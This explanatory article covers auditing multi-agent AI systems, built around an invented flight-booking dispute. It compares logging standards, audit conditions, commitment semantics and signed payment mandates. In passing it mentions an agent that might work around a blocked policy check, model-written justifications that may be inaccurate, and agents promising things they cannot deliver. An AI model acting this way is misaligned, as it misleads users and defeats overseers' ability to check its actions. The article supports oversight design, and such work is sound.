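# Semantic auditability: reconstructing why AI agents reached a joint outcome

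## What does it mean to audit why agents reached an outcome?

Semantic auditability means that when software agents negotiate and act for different people or firms, the system's records let an outsider reconstruct why the agents reached a particular result. The outsider can work out what each party wanted, what terms they agreed, which policies applied and what then happened. The term dates from January 2026. Ordinary software logs seldom make this possible, because engineers designed them for finding faults and the operations they list rarely explain why the agents made a deal.

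### The flight case

A simple example comes from *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual draft still in progress for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. A user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket and would like a refund, but cannot determine which of the three agents was at fault.

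The draft gives no prices, so suppose that the user set a limit of $400 and wanted a refundable fare, and that the ticket cost $1,150.

In this setting, an agent is software that chooses and takes actions for someone, usually with a large language model making the choices. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The flight case has three principals, since the agency's agent acts for the agency and the airline's agent for the airline. Their interests differ, as the airline presumably earns more from a $1,150 ticket than from a $400 one. Kühlewind and Birkholz call any agent invoked by another agent a "sub-agent". They add that the term describes only an agent's position in the chain, so it does not specify whose interests the agency's agent serves.

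Agents affect the world through tool calls. The model writes a structured request, such as a fare search or a card payment, and conventional software executes it. A log is a stored list of these events, usually with timestamps. A trace is the ordered set of records for one task. Those records share an identifier, so an engineer can pick out a single booking from thousands.

### What an ordinary call log contains

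OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for logs and traces. A trace is made up of spans, each of which records one operation. For a tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require the span to include the operation's name, and an error type if the call failed. They recommend including the tool's name and an identifier for the call. The span includes the arguments the agent passed to the tool and the result it returned only if developers switch them on.

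A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, covers the case in which one agent invokes another. It provides for the agent's name, the model, and the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). The messages themselves and the agent's instructions are again optional. With the default settings, the log of the user's agent might look like this, in an invented example:

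| Time | Operation | Name | Tokens in / out | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:07 | chat | language model | 412 / 96 | none |
| 10:02:11 | invoke agent | booking agency's agent | 530 / 210 | none |
| 10:02:48 | execute tool | Payments | – | none |

Every line in the log is accurate, and none indicates a problem. The error column is empty because the agency's agent replied and the payment went through. But the log omits the $400 limit, the wish for a refundable fare and the $1,150 price. Kühlewind and Birkholz similarly complain that financial logs typically contain an entry such as "payment executed" with no clear link to what the user wanted or who approved it.

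At least three histories fit these lines. The user's agent may have left out the limit when it wrote to the agency. The agency's agent may have received the limit and proposed the expensive fare anyway, perhaps because the agency earns a commission on it. Or the airline's agent may have offered a refundable economy seat at $380, then replaced it with the business-class seat after economy sold out. The user's agent would then have accepted the new offer based on its check of the first one. In the first history, the user has a complaint against whoever supplied their agent, and in the second, against the agency. Blame is harder to assign in the third, because the airline may have had the right to change an offer that nobody had accepted yet.

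Switching on the optional fields would help, because they would record the message from the user's agent to the agency. That message would show whether the limit got through, which is enough to distinguish the first history from the other two. OpenTelemetry leaves such content out by default because it is sensitive and often bulky. Even with everything switched on, the conventions list no field for a principal's limits, the terms the parties finally agreed on, or the policy under which an agent treated a purchase as permissible. An investigator would have to find these in free text, if anyone had written them down. The agency and the airline also keep their own logs, which the user ordinarily cannot see.

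Putting the logs side by side may still not be enough. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) describes an airline whose agent looks for hotel rooms after a flight disruption, within a delegated budget. A hotel's agent makes an offer, a compliance check approves it, the hotel's agent revises the offer, and the airline's agent accepts. One log then contains a successful check and another contains an acceptance, but neither necessarily shows that the check covered the version the airline's agent accepted. The commitment may therefore lack valid approval even though both entries are true.

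Eberhardt and Habiba also define what reconstruction would require. An outsider should be able to establish the accepted terms, what those terms depended on, the evidence of authority and the final decision, without relying on the working state of the agent that began the exchange. They first hypothesized that records shared between firms would make this easier than equally well-equipped exchanges between pairs of firms, but narrowed the hypothesis after considering their own case. The airline deals with three competing hotels that are not allowed to see one another's terms, so each hotel can read only its own exchange with the airline, and only the airline can connect all three deals. The narrower hypothesis covers only the airline's side, where shared records may help participants whom the airline trusts with all the deals when they join late or recover after an interruption. Eberhardt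 and Habiba have specified an experiment to test this but have not yet reported results.

### Accountability, auditability, auditing and observability

Writers on agents sometimes use "accountability", "auditability" and "auditing" interchangeably. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) usefully distinguishes them. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and can assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

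In the flight case, auditing would mean collecting the three companies' records and comparing the purchase with the user's limit. Whether this can succeed depends on decisions engineers made long before the purchase. Even a diligent auditor can fail if the evidence was never recorded, as when a log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned. A system can also be auditable without ever being audited. Nian and colleagues hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. They derive formal conditions for an audit from the parts that a defensible verdict must contain.

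Kühlewind and Birkholz confine auditing to the period after the event and put live monitoring outside the scope of their draft. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for decisions and actions to remain reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties both during execution and afterwards. Its guidance makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that directs several agents in a common task, responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations. That works where one company runs the whole arrangement, but in the flight case each agent contacts the next, and it is not obvious that such an operator exists.

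Observability, by contrast, is an engineering term for how well people can tell what is going on inside a running system from the data it emits. Engineers use it to find a slow call, a crash or a runaway bill. They generally trust their own logs, and they can often fill a gap in them by asking a colleague or running the program again. The buyer of a $1,150 ticket can do neither, and has good reason to want evidence that does not depend on the word of the company they are disputing with.

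Nian and colleagues argue that observability is not enough for an audit, even though modern tools store detailed traces of what agents do. A dashboard may show prompts and tool names but omit approvals, the identity of callers and any protection against later changes to the record. An auditor then cannot tell who was responsible or whether the evidence is sound. Their argument rests partly on a 2024 survey of 17 tools, so newer products may do better. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that auditing could still build on an existing standard for passing trace identifiers between systems, if someone extends it to cover identity, delegation and authorisation.

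*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that "more observability" can appear to close an accountability gap even when nobody has gained any power to intervene or obtain a remedy. It distinguishes a trace, which records an event, from accountability evidence, which connects the authority, the policy, the resulting change and the responsible actor to a procedure that can question the action and alter its consequences. This is a stricter standard than that of Nian and colleagues, whose auditor is finished after reaching a verdict about compliance and responsibility. A traveller with a complete record but nowhere to take a refund claim would have accountability in their sense, but would still not have the money back.

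### Where the term comes from

The phrase "semantic auditability" comes from *Liquid Interfaces*, a paper about how programs connect to one another. Correa de Sá, Lopes Filho and Schmiedel (2026) observe that most software communicates through fixed interfaces, which accept requests only in a form their designers set in advance. They describe a logistics agent that has to reroute freight after a storm closes a port. The routing system returns the error "Route Unavailable", and the agent cannot propose an alternative, so a human operator has to query separate systems and negotiate with suppliers by hand.

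They propose that agents negotiate an interface when they need it and discard it afterwards. The Liquid Interface Protocol, which sets the rules for this, has a small set of message types. The right-hand column below applies them to the flight case, with invented details and the assumption that the user's agent made the mistake.

| Message | Function in the protocol | Flight case |
|---|---|---|
| intent | States a goal and opens the interaction | Cheap flight, $400 at most, refundable |
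| offer | Declares a capability that could meet all or part of the goal | Business-class seat, $1,150, non-cancellable |
| accept / reject | Signals agreement or refusal | The user's agent accepts |
| execute | Authorises action under the agreed terms | Issue the ticket and take payment |
| complete | Signals that execution has ended, whether or not it succeeded | Booking finished |
| dissolve | Ends the interaction and invalidates its agreements and permissions | Session closed |

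Under the protocol, agents can act only after they have agreed, and when several agents each contribute a part, they must first agree on the whole arrangement. Stating a goal, negotiating and acting are therefore separate, explicit events. Correa de Sá and colleagues argue that this allows a kind of audit that a log of requests and responses cannot support. An investigator could reconstruct why the agents reached an outcome from the intent, the negotiated terms, the applied policies and the observed outcomes. The researchers consider this ability critical for accountability, regulatory compliance and incident analysis.

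The flight case suggests why the idea is attractive, since the record would let an investigator distinguish three histories that looked identical in the call log. If the record matched the table, the investigator could see that the user's agent had accepted a price nearly three times the limit. If the intent message to the agency contained no limit, the investigator would ask what the user's agent had done with the limit. If the agents had agreed on $380 but the airline charged $1,150, the investigator would look at the agency and the airline.

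However, the messages only partly match the four elements. Policies have no message of their own, although intent and terms do. In the paper's design, an organisation checks the stated goal against its rules before negotiation begins, but none of the message types carries the result of that check. If the user's employer forbade business-class travel, the six rows above would not show whether anyone had applied the rule. The "complete" message signals only that execution has ended, so a useful record of the outcome also needs the class, price and fare conditions. The last message also poses a problem because it invalidates the agreements that an auditor would want to examine.

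*Liquid Interfaces* is a conceptual paper and reports no empirical evaluation. Correa de Sá and colleagues leave implementations, performance and testing to ongoing and future work. They discuss semantic auditability in a few short paragraphs and describe no actual audit using such records. The design claim that the four elements suffice is plausible but so far untested.

The four elements can explain the outcome in one sense, by showing that the user's agent accepted terms outside its limit. They cannot show why the model behind the agent did so. It may have misread the instruction, lost track of it or given more weight to something else. The paper partly addresses this by having the language model that matches a request to agents return a suitability score between 0 and 1 for each candidate and a written justification. But the justification is the model's own account of its choice, so the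 stored text may be inaccurate.

Later work offers similar lists but has not settled on one. Kühlewind and Birkholz hold that auditability requires a link between intent, delegation, authorisation and execution. Their list includes delegation, which the four elements leave out and which matters a lot when a request passes through three companies, but it does not name negotiated terms as a separate item. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026), a research manifesto, uses the similar phrase "semantic audit logs". It presents them as one candidate answer to the open question of which kinds of record would make agents' behaviour accountable "without requiring full model interpretability", that is, without anyone having to understand the model's inner workings.

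## What must be recorded before an outcome can be explained?

One way to decide what to record is to start from the finding an auditor has to defend and work out what evidence each part of it needs. Nian and colleagues do this by breaking an audit verdict into five parts, each of which depends on its own condition.

| Part of the verdict | Condition it depends on | Example from the flight case |
|---|---|---|
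| The action | Action recoverability: the record holds enough detail to reconstruct what happened | Which ticket the agent bought, from whom and at what price |
| Its context | Lifecycle coverage: the record shows the phases of the work, including retries, approvals and handovers | Whether the agent tried other fares or asked the user first |
| The policy result | Policy checkability: the record contains what each rule needs | Whether the purchase respected the $400 limit |
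| The responsible party | Responsibility attribution: the record traces the action back to a principal | Whether the limit got lost at the user's agent, the agency or the airline |
| The integrity guarantee | Evidence integrity: something protects the record from silent changes | Whether the airline could have edited its entry after the complaint |

Nian and colleagues argue that all five conditions are necessary, because each can fail while the other four hold. For example, a log may look complete but sit in a database table that its owner can rewrite. The other conditions depend on integrity, because an auditor cannot rely on any entry that someone may have altered.

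It is less certain that five conditions are enough. Nian and colleagues consider timeliness as a sixth but include it in policy checkability, and they treat privacy as a constraint on record design. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the list is complete. They also have not yet audited a deployed system on all five conditions and reached a verdict.

### Scoring the flight case

Nian and colleagues attach two measures to each condition. Three of the ten are especially useful for seeing what a log lacks:

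- **Action coverage** is the number of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record, divided by the number that took place.
- **Record fidelity** is the fraction of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action, averaged over the recorded actions.
- **The share of policies decidable** is the number of policies for which the record yields "comply" or "violate", divided by the number of policies under audit.

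Suppose the purchase of the $1,150 ticket involved 12 relevant actions, and the available logs contain nine of them. The missing three are the agent's request for the user's approval, the reply, and an earlier offer that the agent turned down. Action coverage is 9/12, or 0.75. Suppose also that an auditor needs eight fields to reconstruct each action, or 72 for the nine recorded actions, and that every entry lacks one of them, the arguments the agent passed in its call. The logs then contain 63 of the 72 fields, so record fidelity is 63/72, or 0.875.

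The auditor then checks four policies:

| Policy | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The fare is at most $400 | The log holds the user's limit and the ticket price | Broken |
| The fare is refundable | The log holds the ticket's fare conditions | Broken |
| The user approves any purchase above $400 | The approval request and the reply are missing | Undecidable |
| The agent sends no passport data to the agency | The call arguments are missing | Undecidable |

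The share of policies decidable is 2/4, or 0.5. The first two scores look respectable, but the log doesn't show whether the user approved the $1,150 fare, which is probably the most important question in the dispute. If the user approved it, the breach of the original limit is hardly grounds for a refund, but if the user refused, the agent's supplier has a serious problem. Averages hide this because they give a missing approval the same weight as a missing timestamp.

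Nian and colleagues call an execution auditable when its scores on seven of the measures meet thresholds chosen for the deployment. They give no guidance on setting them. The flight log would meet all three thresholds if a company required 0.7 on coverage and fidelity and 0.5 on policies.

The coverage score also requires someone to know that there were 12 actions, which can't be determined from the nine entries alone. Engineers can count the actions in a test they set up, but an outside auditor may have to infer the total from other companies' logs. Nian and colleagues recognise a similar problem with phases, because their measure cannot by itself distinguish an approval step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that systems may need to explicitly log when they enter and leave each phase.

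### Why more entries may not help

The two undecidable policies illustrate Nian and colleagues' Proposition 1. The proposition holds that a policy is undecidable if even one field it needs is missing from the record of every step that could supply it, however many events the log contains.

To decide whether the policy was followed, an auditor pools the fields recovered from all the relevant steps, and the pool must contain every field the policy needs. If a needed field is missing from every step, it is also missing from the pool, so the record supports neither "comply" nor "violate". In the flight case, however many more fare searches the airline logged, the auditor would still not know whether the user approved the purchase.

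Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result. It is useful because it shifts attention from how much engineers log to which fields they log, a choice they make before anything goes wrong. But it depends on the missing field being necessary. Consider a rule that a fare must be refundable or cost less than $100. A refundable ticket satisfies the rule even if the price is missing from the log. Treating the price as always required would wrongly label this policy undecidable.

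An older method, from Garg, Jia and Datta's *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011), handles such cases more precisely. It treats each basic fact as true, false or unknown according to the log. The algorithm evaluates as much of a policy as it can from the log, then outputs a "residual" policy containing the remaining conditions. They prove that the algorithm always terminates and that the residual policy gives the same answer as the original however the log later grows.

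Garg and colleagues also distinguish four ways a log can be incomplete, which suggest different remedies. Information may be held at another site. For example, if the agency's server has the message that would show whether the agency received passport data, the auditor can ask the agency for that message. A rule may concern the future, such as a refund due within 30 days, so the auditor has to wait. Some facts require human judgement. Finally, the log may have missed past events, and if nobody else kept a record of the user's approval, the auditor may never recover it.

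### What each element has to contain

Correa de Sá and colleagues named four elements of an explanation: intent, negotiated terms, applied policies and observed outcomes. The flight case shows how much detail each needs.

The record of the user's intent should contain the original instruction, its limits, and any later changes with their times. If the user raised the limit to $1,200 halfway through the negotiation, an auditor who saw only the first instruction would blame the agent unfairly. The user's instruction should also be kept separate from the message the agent sent to the agency, because the agent may have left the limit out.

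The word "intent" can be misleading because it doesn't always refer to what the user wants. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) uses it for a structured description of an action that a program proposes to take. Under that definition, "buy this ticket for $1,150" is an intent, and a log could hold thousands of intents without recording the user's $400 limit.

An auditor needs a record of each offer's terms, including its price and conditions, who made it, how long it stood, and whether the other side accepted, refused or replaced it. Each version of an offer also needs its own identifier. With these identifiers, an auditor could see that the offer checked in Eberhardt and Habiba's hotel example was different from the one accepted.

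**Policy.** A rule's name is not enough, because rules change. de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, provide a striking example from the AI lab of the bank Grupo Santander. Six evaluators built on language models assessed six technical proposals for keeping computers in agreement when some of them fail or misbehave. The researchers then applied four decision rules:

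| Decision rule | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|
| Any evaluator can veto | 0 of 6 |
| The average score must reach 0.6 | 6 of 6 |
| A multi-stage rule designed by the evaluators | 2 of 6 |
| The same rule after one revision of its settings | 3 of 6 |

The proposals and the evaluators stayed the same. One proposal failed under the first version of the multi-stage rule and passed under the second, so an auditor who did not know which version was used could not explain either result. The researchers ran each rule only once, so the counts may not be typical, but the need to record the version does not depend on them.

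The record should also include the information the policy used and the result of each rule. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a service that checks agents' tool calls before they run. For each decision, it stores the call's input, every rule's result, the policy version and an identifier that matches the decision to the request. If the service decides without data that a rule needed, such as a count of recent calls, it marks that rule "not evaluated" instead of passed. It can also run a policy in a trial mode, which allows calls the policy would have denied and records both facts. A log with a single "allowed" field would not show that a rule had not been evaluated or that the policy would have denied the call.

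An auditor who has the saved inputs can run the policy again. McCann proposes replaying old requests against a different policy to see how the decisions would have changed. Replay works only if the policy always gives the same answer to the same inputs, and if the record preserves any outside information the policy used, such as the exchange rate at the time.

The party that carried out the action should record the outcome, because an approved action may never run. Shaw tested the service by crashing, freezing or disconnecting its components during 70 runs totalling 155,946 requests. The record contained every decision that reached a client, but it also contained decisions for 287 requests that never got an answer and 4,548 decisions that arrived after the client's two-second deadline. If a client refuses to act without a timely answer, such entries can describe approved calls that never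 ran.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes an evidence record that includes the policy clauses behind each decision and a report from every enforcement point on whether it carried out its instruction. In the flight case, the equivalent of that report would be the airline's own entry for the ticket it issued.

### Rejected options, blocked attempts and retries

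A traveller who asks why an agent bought a $1,150 ticket usually wants to know why it did not buy a cheaper one. The accepted offer alone does not explain this. Suppose the flight log omits an offer for a refundable economy seat at $380. The agent may have misread the offer's conditions, a company rule may have blocked the airline, or the payment may have failed before the agent tried again with a different fare. The fault lies somewhere different in each case, but a log of only successful actions is consistent with all three.

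Nian and colleagues describe a similar problem with an office agent that looks up customer records and sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent changed the text and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without a record of those steps, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent did its job normally or found a way around the rule.

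Several designs therefore deliberately record refusals. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) requires a record of rejected approvals and policy exceptions, and allows the record of a group decision to include arguments, dissent and uncertainty. The record format in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a field for rejected alternatives, each with a reason and a pointer to the step that ruled it out. In one example, an agent diagnosing a server fault rules out a network problem because its first check could reach every machine. The pointer lets an auditor compare that reason with the result of the check instead of relying on the agent's explanation alone.

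When several agents share a resource, one agent's request may be refused because of another's. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the example of a $100,000 budget and two agents that want to spend $45,000 and $60,000. Either request would fit alone, but together they exceed the budget. In Sterling's design, a coordinating agent sees the whole budget, accepts or refuses each request, and logs every refusal with the rule that acceptance would have broken. The refused agent's own log might show only that its request failed.

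Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, proposes a "decision artifact" that stores the goal, the policy versions, the circumstances, the options considered, and the reasons for rejecting some of them, and tried to measure how much this information adds. The artifact contained the answers to all six audit questions, while a log that recorded only whether each proposed action passed its checks contained the answers to two. Chernov chose the questions and designed the artifact, so the score is better read as an illustration than as an independent test. But Chernov is right that a system that examines one proposal at a time has no alternatives to record.

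Complete coverage is harder to achieve in existing software. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, examined ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework with 200 source files, and found no structured audit trail of agents' actions. Approval code was scattered across 17 files, only one of which belonged to the approval module. To log every refusal, a developer would have to find every place where one could occur. Yu proposes an audit trail that records why an agent acted as well as what it did, but the sample code stores only the time, session, action, phase and error details, with no field for the reason.

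Even a full list of rejected offers covers only the options the agent found. If the agent searched the wrong dates, a cheaper flight on the right dates would not be on the list. An auditor would need the search arguments to discover this, but all nine entries in the flight log lack them.

### How existing designs compare

The coordination study at Grupo Santander has one of the fuller logs. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz record the decision rule with its version and settings, the text of each proposal, and each evaluator's answers, scores and objections. For rules that involve discussion, they also log how support changed between rounds and why the discussion ended. A final entry links the decision to the evaluators' inputs. An auditor could use these records to explain why a proposal failed and whose objection mattered.

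It is a less useful model for the flight case. All the evaluators worked for the same organisation on a fixed task, so there were no separate principals and no bargaining over terms. The outcome was only "accept" or "reject", and nothing happened afterwards that someone else would need to confirm. The researchers also point out that a decision can be auditable and still be incorrect.

Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for its Agent Governance Toolkit, is meant for general use. One of its entry formats, for networks of agents, requires only an identifier, a time, an event type, the agent and the action, which adds little to an ordinary call log in the flight case. The policy version, the approver and a hash of the call arguments are optional. A hash is a short code computed from data, which lets an auditor check whether a supplied copy matches the original. It does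 not reveal the original, so an auditor still could not check the passport policy unless someone had also kept the arguments.

The optional fields are also weakly protected. Each entry can carry a hash of its main contents to expose later changes, but in version 1.0 the hash doesn't cover the policy version, the approver or the hash of the arguments. The draft warns verifiers not to rely on these fields to detect tampering, and Microsoft plans to cover them in version 1.1. The outcome field is optional and defaults to "success", so an entry can show success when nobody recorded a result.

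Microsoft's toolkit can assemble a fuller account afterwards, called a Decision Bill of Materials. Its five required fields are the agent's identity, its trust score at the time, the policy rules evaluated, the type of action and the decision. Each field also has a label showing whether the system observed or inferred the value. But the "completeness score" counts only the required fields. The link to the original goal and the chain of delegation are optional, so the record of the flight purchase could score a perfect 1.0 without including the $400 limit.

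Timing could cause another gap. By default, the toolkit looks for audit entries within five seconds of the decision. In the invented call log from the flight case, the user's agent paid 37 seconds after contacting the agency, so a reconstruction of the payment would miss the audit entry for that contact. A later step that collects traces by identifier might recover some of the information.

| | Coordination study | Microsoft's draft | Chernov's decision artifact |
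|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Fixed task and constraints | Optional link to a parent goal | Goal with its parameters and preferences |
| Terms | Full text of proposals | No dedicated field | Options considered, without bargaining |
| Policy | Rule, version and settings | Rules evaluated; version optional | Versions of the policies evaluated |
| Outcome | Accept or reject | Optional; defaults to "success" | Chosen plan, before execution |
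| Rejected options | Scores and objections for each | Denied actions, but no field for refused offers | Listed with reasons |

None of the three designs would fully explain the flight purchase. The coordination study and Chernov's artifact record the choice better, while Microsoft's format is closer to something a company could attach to many different agents. Combining them seems feasible because Microsoft's entries have room for additional data. But if the extra fields remain optional, an auditor may discover only after a dispute that nobody filled them in.

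Microsoft and Shaw also make opposite choices about what to do when recording fails. Microsoft's draft does not let audit capture delay a decision, and it drops the oldest governance events when their queue is full. Shaw's service withholds its answer until it has saved the record. This protects coverage but limits speed. On one laptop, a single customer organisation could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions per second with acceptable delays.

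### Policies such as "get a good deal"

This framework covers only rules a machine can check, a limitation Nian and colleagues accept. They confine their definitions and evidence to "structural" policies, such as a requirement for approval before a particular tool call. They leave policies that depend on meaning as an open problem, though these are often the ones people care about most. For example, a traveller is more likely to ask for a good deal than to write four precise rules about fares.

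One response is to turn the vague instruction into a precise rule. "Get a good deal" could become "no refused offer that met the user's limits was cheaper than the accepted one". This rule covers a collection of offers, and simple rule languages cannot express such rules. Chernov found that comparisons of single values could express 3 of 49 policies in a public library of rules for managing computing clusters. Allowing rules about every item in a collection raised this to only 28.

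The precise version of a rule may also fail to serve its purpose. A $390 ticket with three overnight connections could satisfy the rule and still be a terrible deal. Sterling's design comes with proofs that agents never break its rules, but the guarantee explicitly excludes badly specified rules, which the system will still enforce exactly as written.

A more realistic approach is to let software check what it can and leave the rest to a person. Garg and colleagues applied their method to the 84 clauses on disclosing health information in the privacy rule under HIPAA, a US health law. They estimated that software could settle every condition in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. Other conditions depend on judgement, such as whether a hospital believes a death was suspicious. The algorithm leaves these in the residual policy for a human reviewer. Instructions to a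 travel agent are usually looser than legislation, so the share that software can settle may well be smaller.

The objection therefore limits what an automated audit can conclude, but the record is no less important, because a person judging whether the traveller got a good deal would need the original wording of the request, the offers available at the time, and the reasons for refusing them. Even with a complete record, two reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether saving $200 was worth an extra connection.

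## How can the terms that agents negotiate be recorded?

Researchers were debating how to give agents' messages a checkable meaning long before agents ran on language models. Two early languages, KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and its successor from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), shaped this debate. Both labelled each message with the act it performed, such as telling, asking or proposing. The idea came from speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats speaking as a form of action. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a soccer referee, who changes the state of the game by saying "foul", whereas a player saying it does not.

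### Private beliefs and public commitments

A label such as "inform" still needs a definition. FIPA's language had 22 message types, and *CBCL* (2026) notes that the language defined them by the agents' mental states. For example, an agent could properly inform another that a fare cost $380 only if it believed this and did not believe the other already knew.

In the late 1990s, Munindar Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* objected that nobody can determine beliefs and intentions in a uniform way across agents that different people have built. One company's program may have no component that corresponds to a belief, and another company may refuse to let outsiders inspect its program. An auditor who had every message still could not tell whether an agent had used "inform" correctly. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) makes the same objection, arguing that a standard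 does not count as one if nobody can test compliance with it.

The mental definitions are also a poor fit for bargaining. If an airline's agent closed a deal by repeating "so the fare is $380", it would break FIPA's rule, because it would believe the other agent already knew the price. Bluffing about a final offer would also break the rule.

Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. Auctions work this way, since a bidder who raises a hand is committed to the price regardless of what they privately intended. An auditor can check a commitment against later events without inspecting either agent's program. According to *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026), definitions of this kind are preferred in many modern approaches. These definitions don't establish whether an agent's private reasoning matched its public messages.

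### The life of a commitment

Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019) describe a commitment as a promise from a debtor to a creditor to bring about one condition (the consequent) if another condition (the antecedent) comes true first. Researchers write it as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). In the flight case, an offer of a refundable economy seat would be:

C(airline, user, user pays $380, airline issues a refundable economy ticket)

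Later events move the commitment from one state to another:

| Event | State of the airline's commitment |
|---|---|
| The airline's agent makes the offer | Created, and conditional on payment |
| The user's agent pays $380 | In force: the airline now owes the ticket |
| The airline issues the ticket | Fulfilled |
| The airline cancels after payment, or can no longer issue the ticket | Violated |
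| The airline withdraws the offer before payment | Cancelled, with no violation |
| The offer runs out and nobody has paid | Expired |

Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, works through the same progression for a buyer who promises to pay once the goods arrive.

These states help determine whether the airline broke a promise in the history where it replaced a $380 economy seat with a $1,150 business-class seat. It did if the user's agent paid before the airline withdrew the economy offer, but not if the withdrawal came first. If the airline had also promised to hold the fare for ten minutes, that would be a separate commitment, and withdrawing the offer early would violate it even if the agent hadn't paid.

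Companies can disagree about the order of events. If a payment and a withdrawal cross in transit, each company's log may accurately show that it sent its own message before the other's arrived. The parties need a rule for such cases, and each log needs to record both when the other side sent a message and when it arrived.

This case is more complicated because the agency sells a ticket that the airline issues. Singh handles a similar case, with a seller and a shipper, by nesting one commitment inside another. Here the agency would promise that once the user pays, the airline will owe the user a ticket. The agency has broken its promise if the user pays and the airline never takes on that obligation, but the airline is at fault if it takes on the obligation and then doesn't issue the ticket.

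None of this would show a violation in the actual purchase. The airline issued the ticket it had offered, so every commitment between the companies was fulfilled. The failure was between the user and their own agent, so the record also needs the agent's mandate, a statement of what it may do for the user.

Agents can also make promises they have no means of keeping. *Empty Commitments* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests for this by checking for a tool call that would make the promise possible. It does not compare the call's arguments with the promise, so an agent that promised a $380 refund and then requested one of $38 could pass. An auditor of a real dispute would have to compare the amounts.

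### Typed offers

*G2CP* (2026) observes that most agents built on language models now write to each other in ordinary prose instead of the old formal languages. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) points out that natural language can express nuances that formal languages cannot, and that developers no longer have to design and share a vocabulary before their agents can talk.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google announced in 2025, standardizes how one agent finds another, sends it a task and follows the task's progress. However, a status of "completed" does not include the agreed price, so the terms remain wherever the agents happened to write them.

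*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) adds typed messages that agents send inside A2A. An offer must include the task's identifier, the turn, the proposed terms and a deadline. An acceptance must cite the offer it accepts, and an agent that leaves the negotiation must give a reason code. A program between the agents can check each message before passing it on. In the hotel case, the citation would show which version of the offer the airline's agent accepted.

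They tested this on a simple bargaining task with two language models, running 30 trials in each condition. With typed messages, every negotiation ended in a measured agreement. With free text, the smaller model appeared to fail in three trials out of 30, so Albayaydh and Zhao read the transcripts:

- In one, the agents had agreed on a split of 60 and 40 units, but neither wrote the word "ACCEPT" that the parser was looking for.
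- In another, the agent wrote "ACCEPT" on the same line as the terms, while the parser expected it on a line of its own.
- In the last, the agent attached "ACCEPT" to its own counter-proposal.

The first two were real agreements that the software missed. The last is more troubling for an auditor, because a careful human reader could not be sure that a deal existed. The trials were small and the models fairly weak, so the error rate may not apply to current agents. But typed acceptances would remove this doubt however good the model is.

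In the same experiment, the logger saved the conversations but not which set of principals' preferences the agents had in each trial. When the researchers recovered the two missed agreements, they therefore had the full terms but could not calculate how good the deals were.

### Signed mandates in payment protocols

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, tries to preserve the principal's side with signed mandates. Its first version had three types of mandate, including an "Intent Mandate" for purchases made in the user's absence. Version 0.2 has two. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how a purchase works when the user is away:

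1. The agent repeats back to the user what it thinks it should buy. The user approves the limits on a screen that no language model controls, which creates signed "open" mandates.
2. The agent negotiates with the merchant, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that one checkout. They contain a hash of the checkout and another hash that ties them to the open mandates.
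4. The merchant and the payment companies check the closed mandates against the user's limits, using conventional software, and return signed receipts or errors.

An open payment mandate with a $400 maximum would have stopped the $1,150 ticket, because the payment would have failed the check in the last step. The wish for a refundable fare is harder to enforce. The built-in constraints cover things such as merchants, item identifiers, amounts and payment dates, but not refundability. In AP2's sample checkout, the return terms are free text, "30-day returns". A non-refundable ticket at $390 could therefore pass every check, unless the user had approved only item identifiers for refundable fares. Developers can define further constraints if they also specify how software should evaluate them.

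In a dispute, an investigator can recompute the hashes to check that the mandates, checkout and receipts belong together. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* presents the result as evidence of what the user and each other party saw. It does not cover how to keep and retrieve these documents, or how one shopping agent delegates a mandate to another. The omission of delegation matters when a purchase passes through several agents, as the flight did.

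Card networks' own schemes may record something different. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, as a way to authenticate the agent that contacts a merchant. That would help to show that the user's agent made the request, but not that the user had set a limit of $400.

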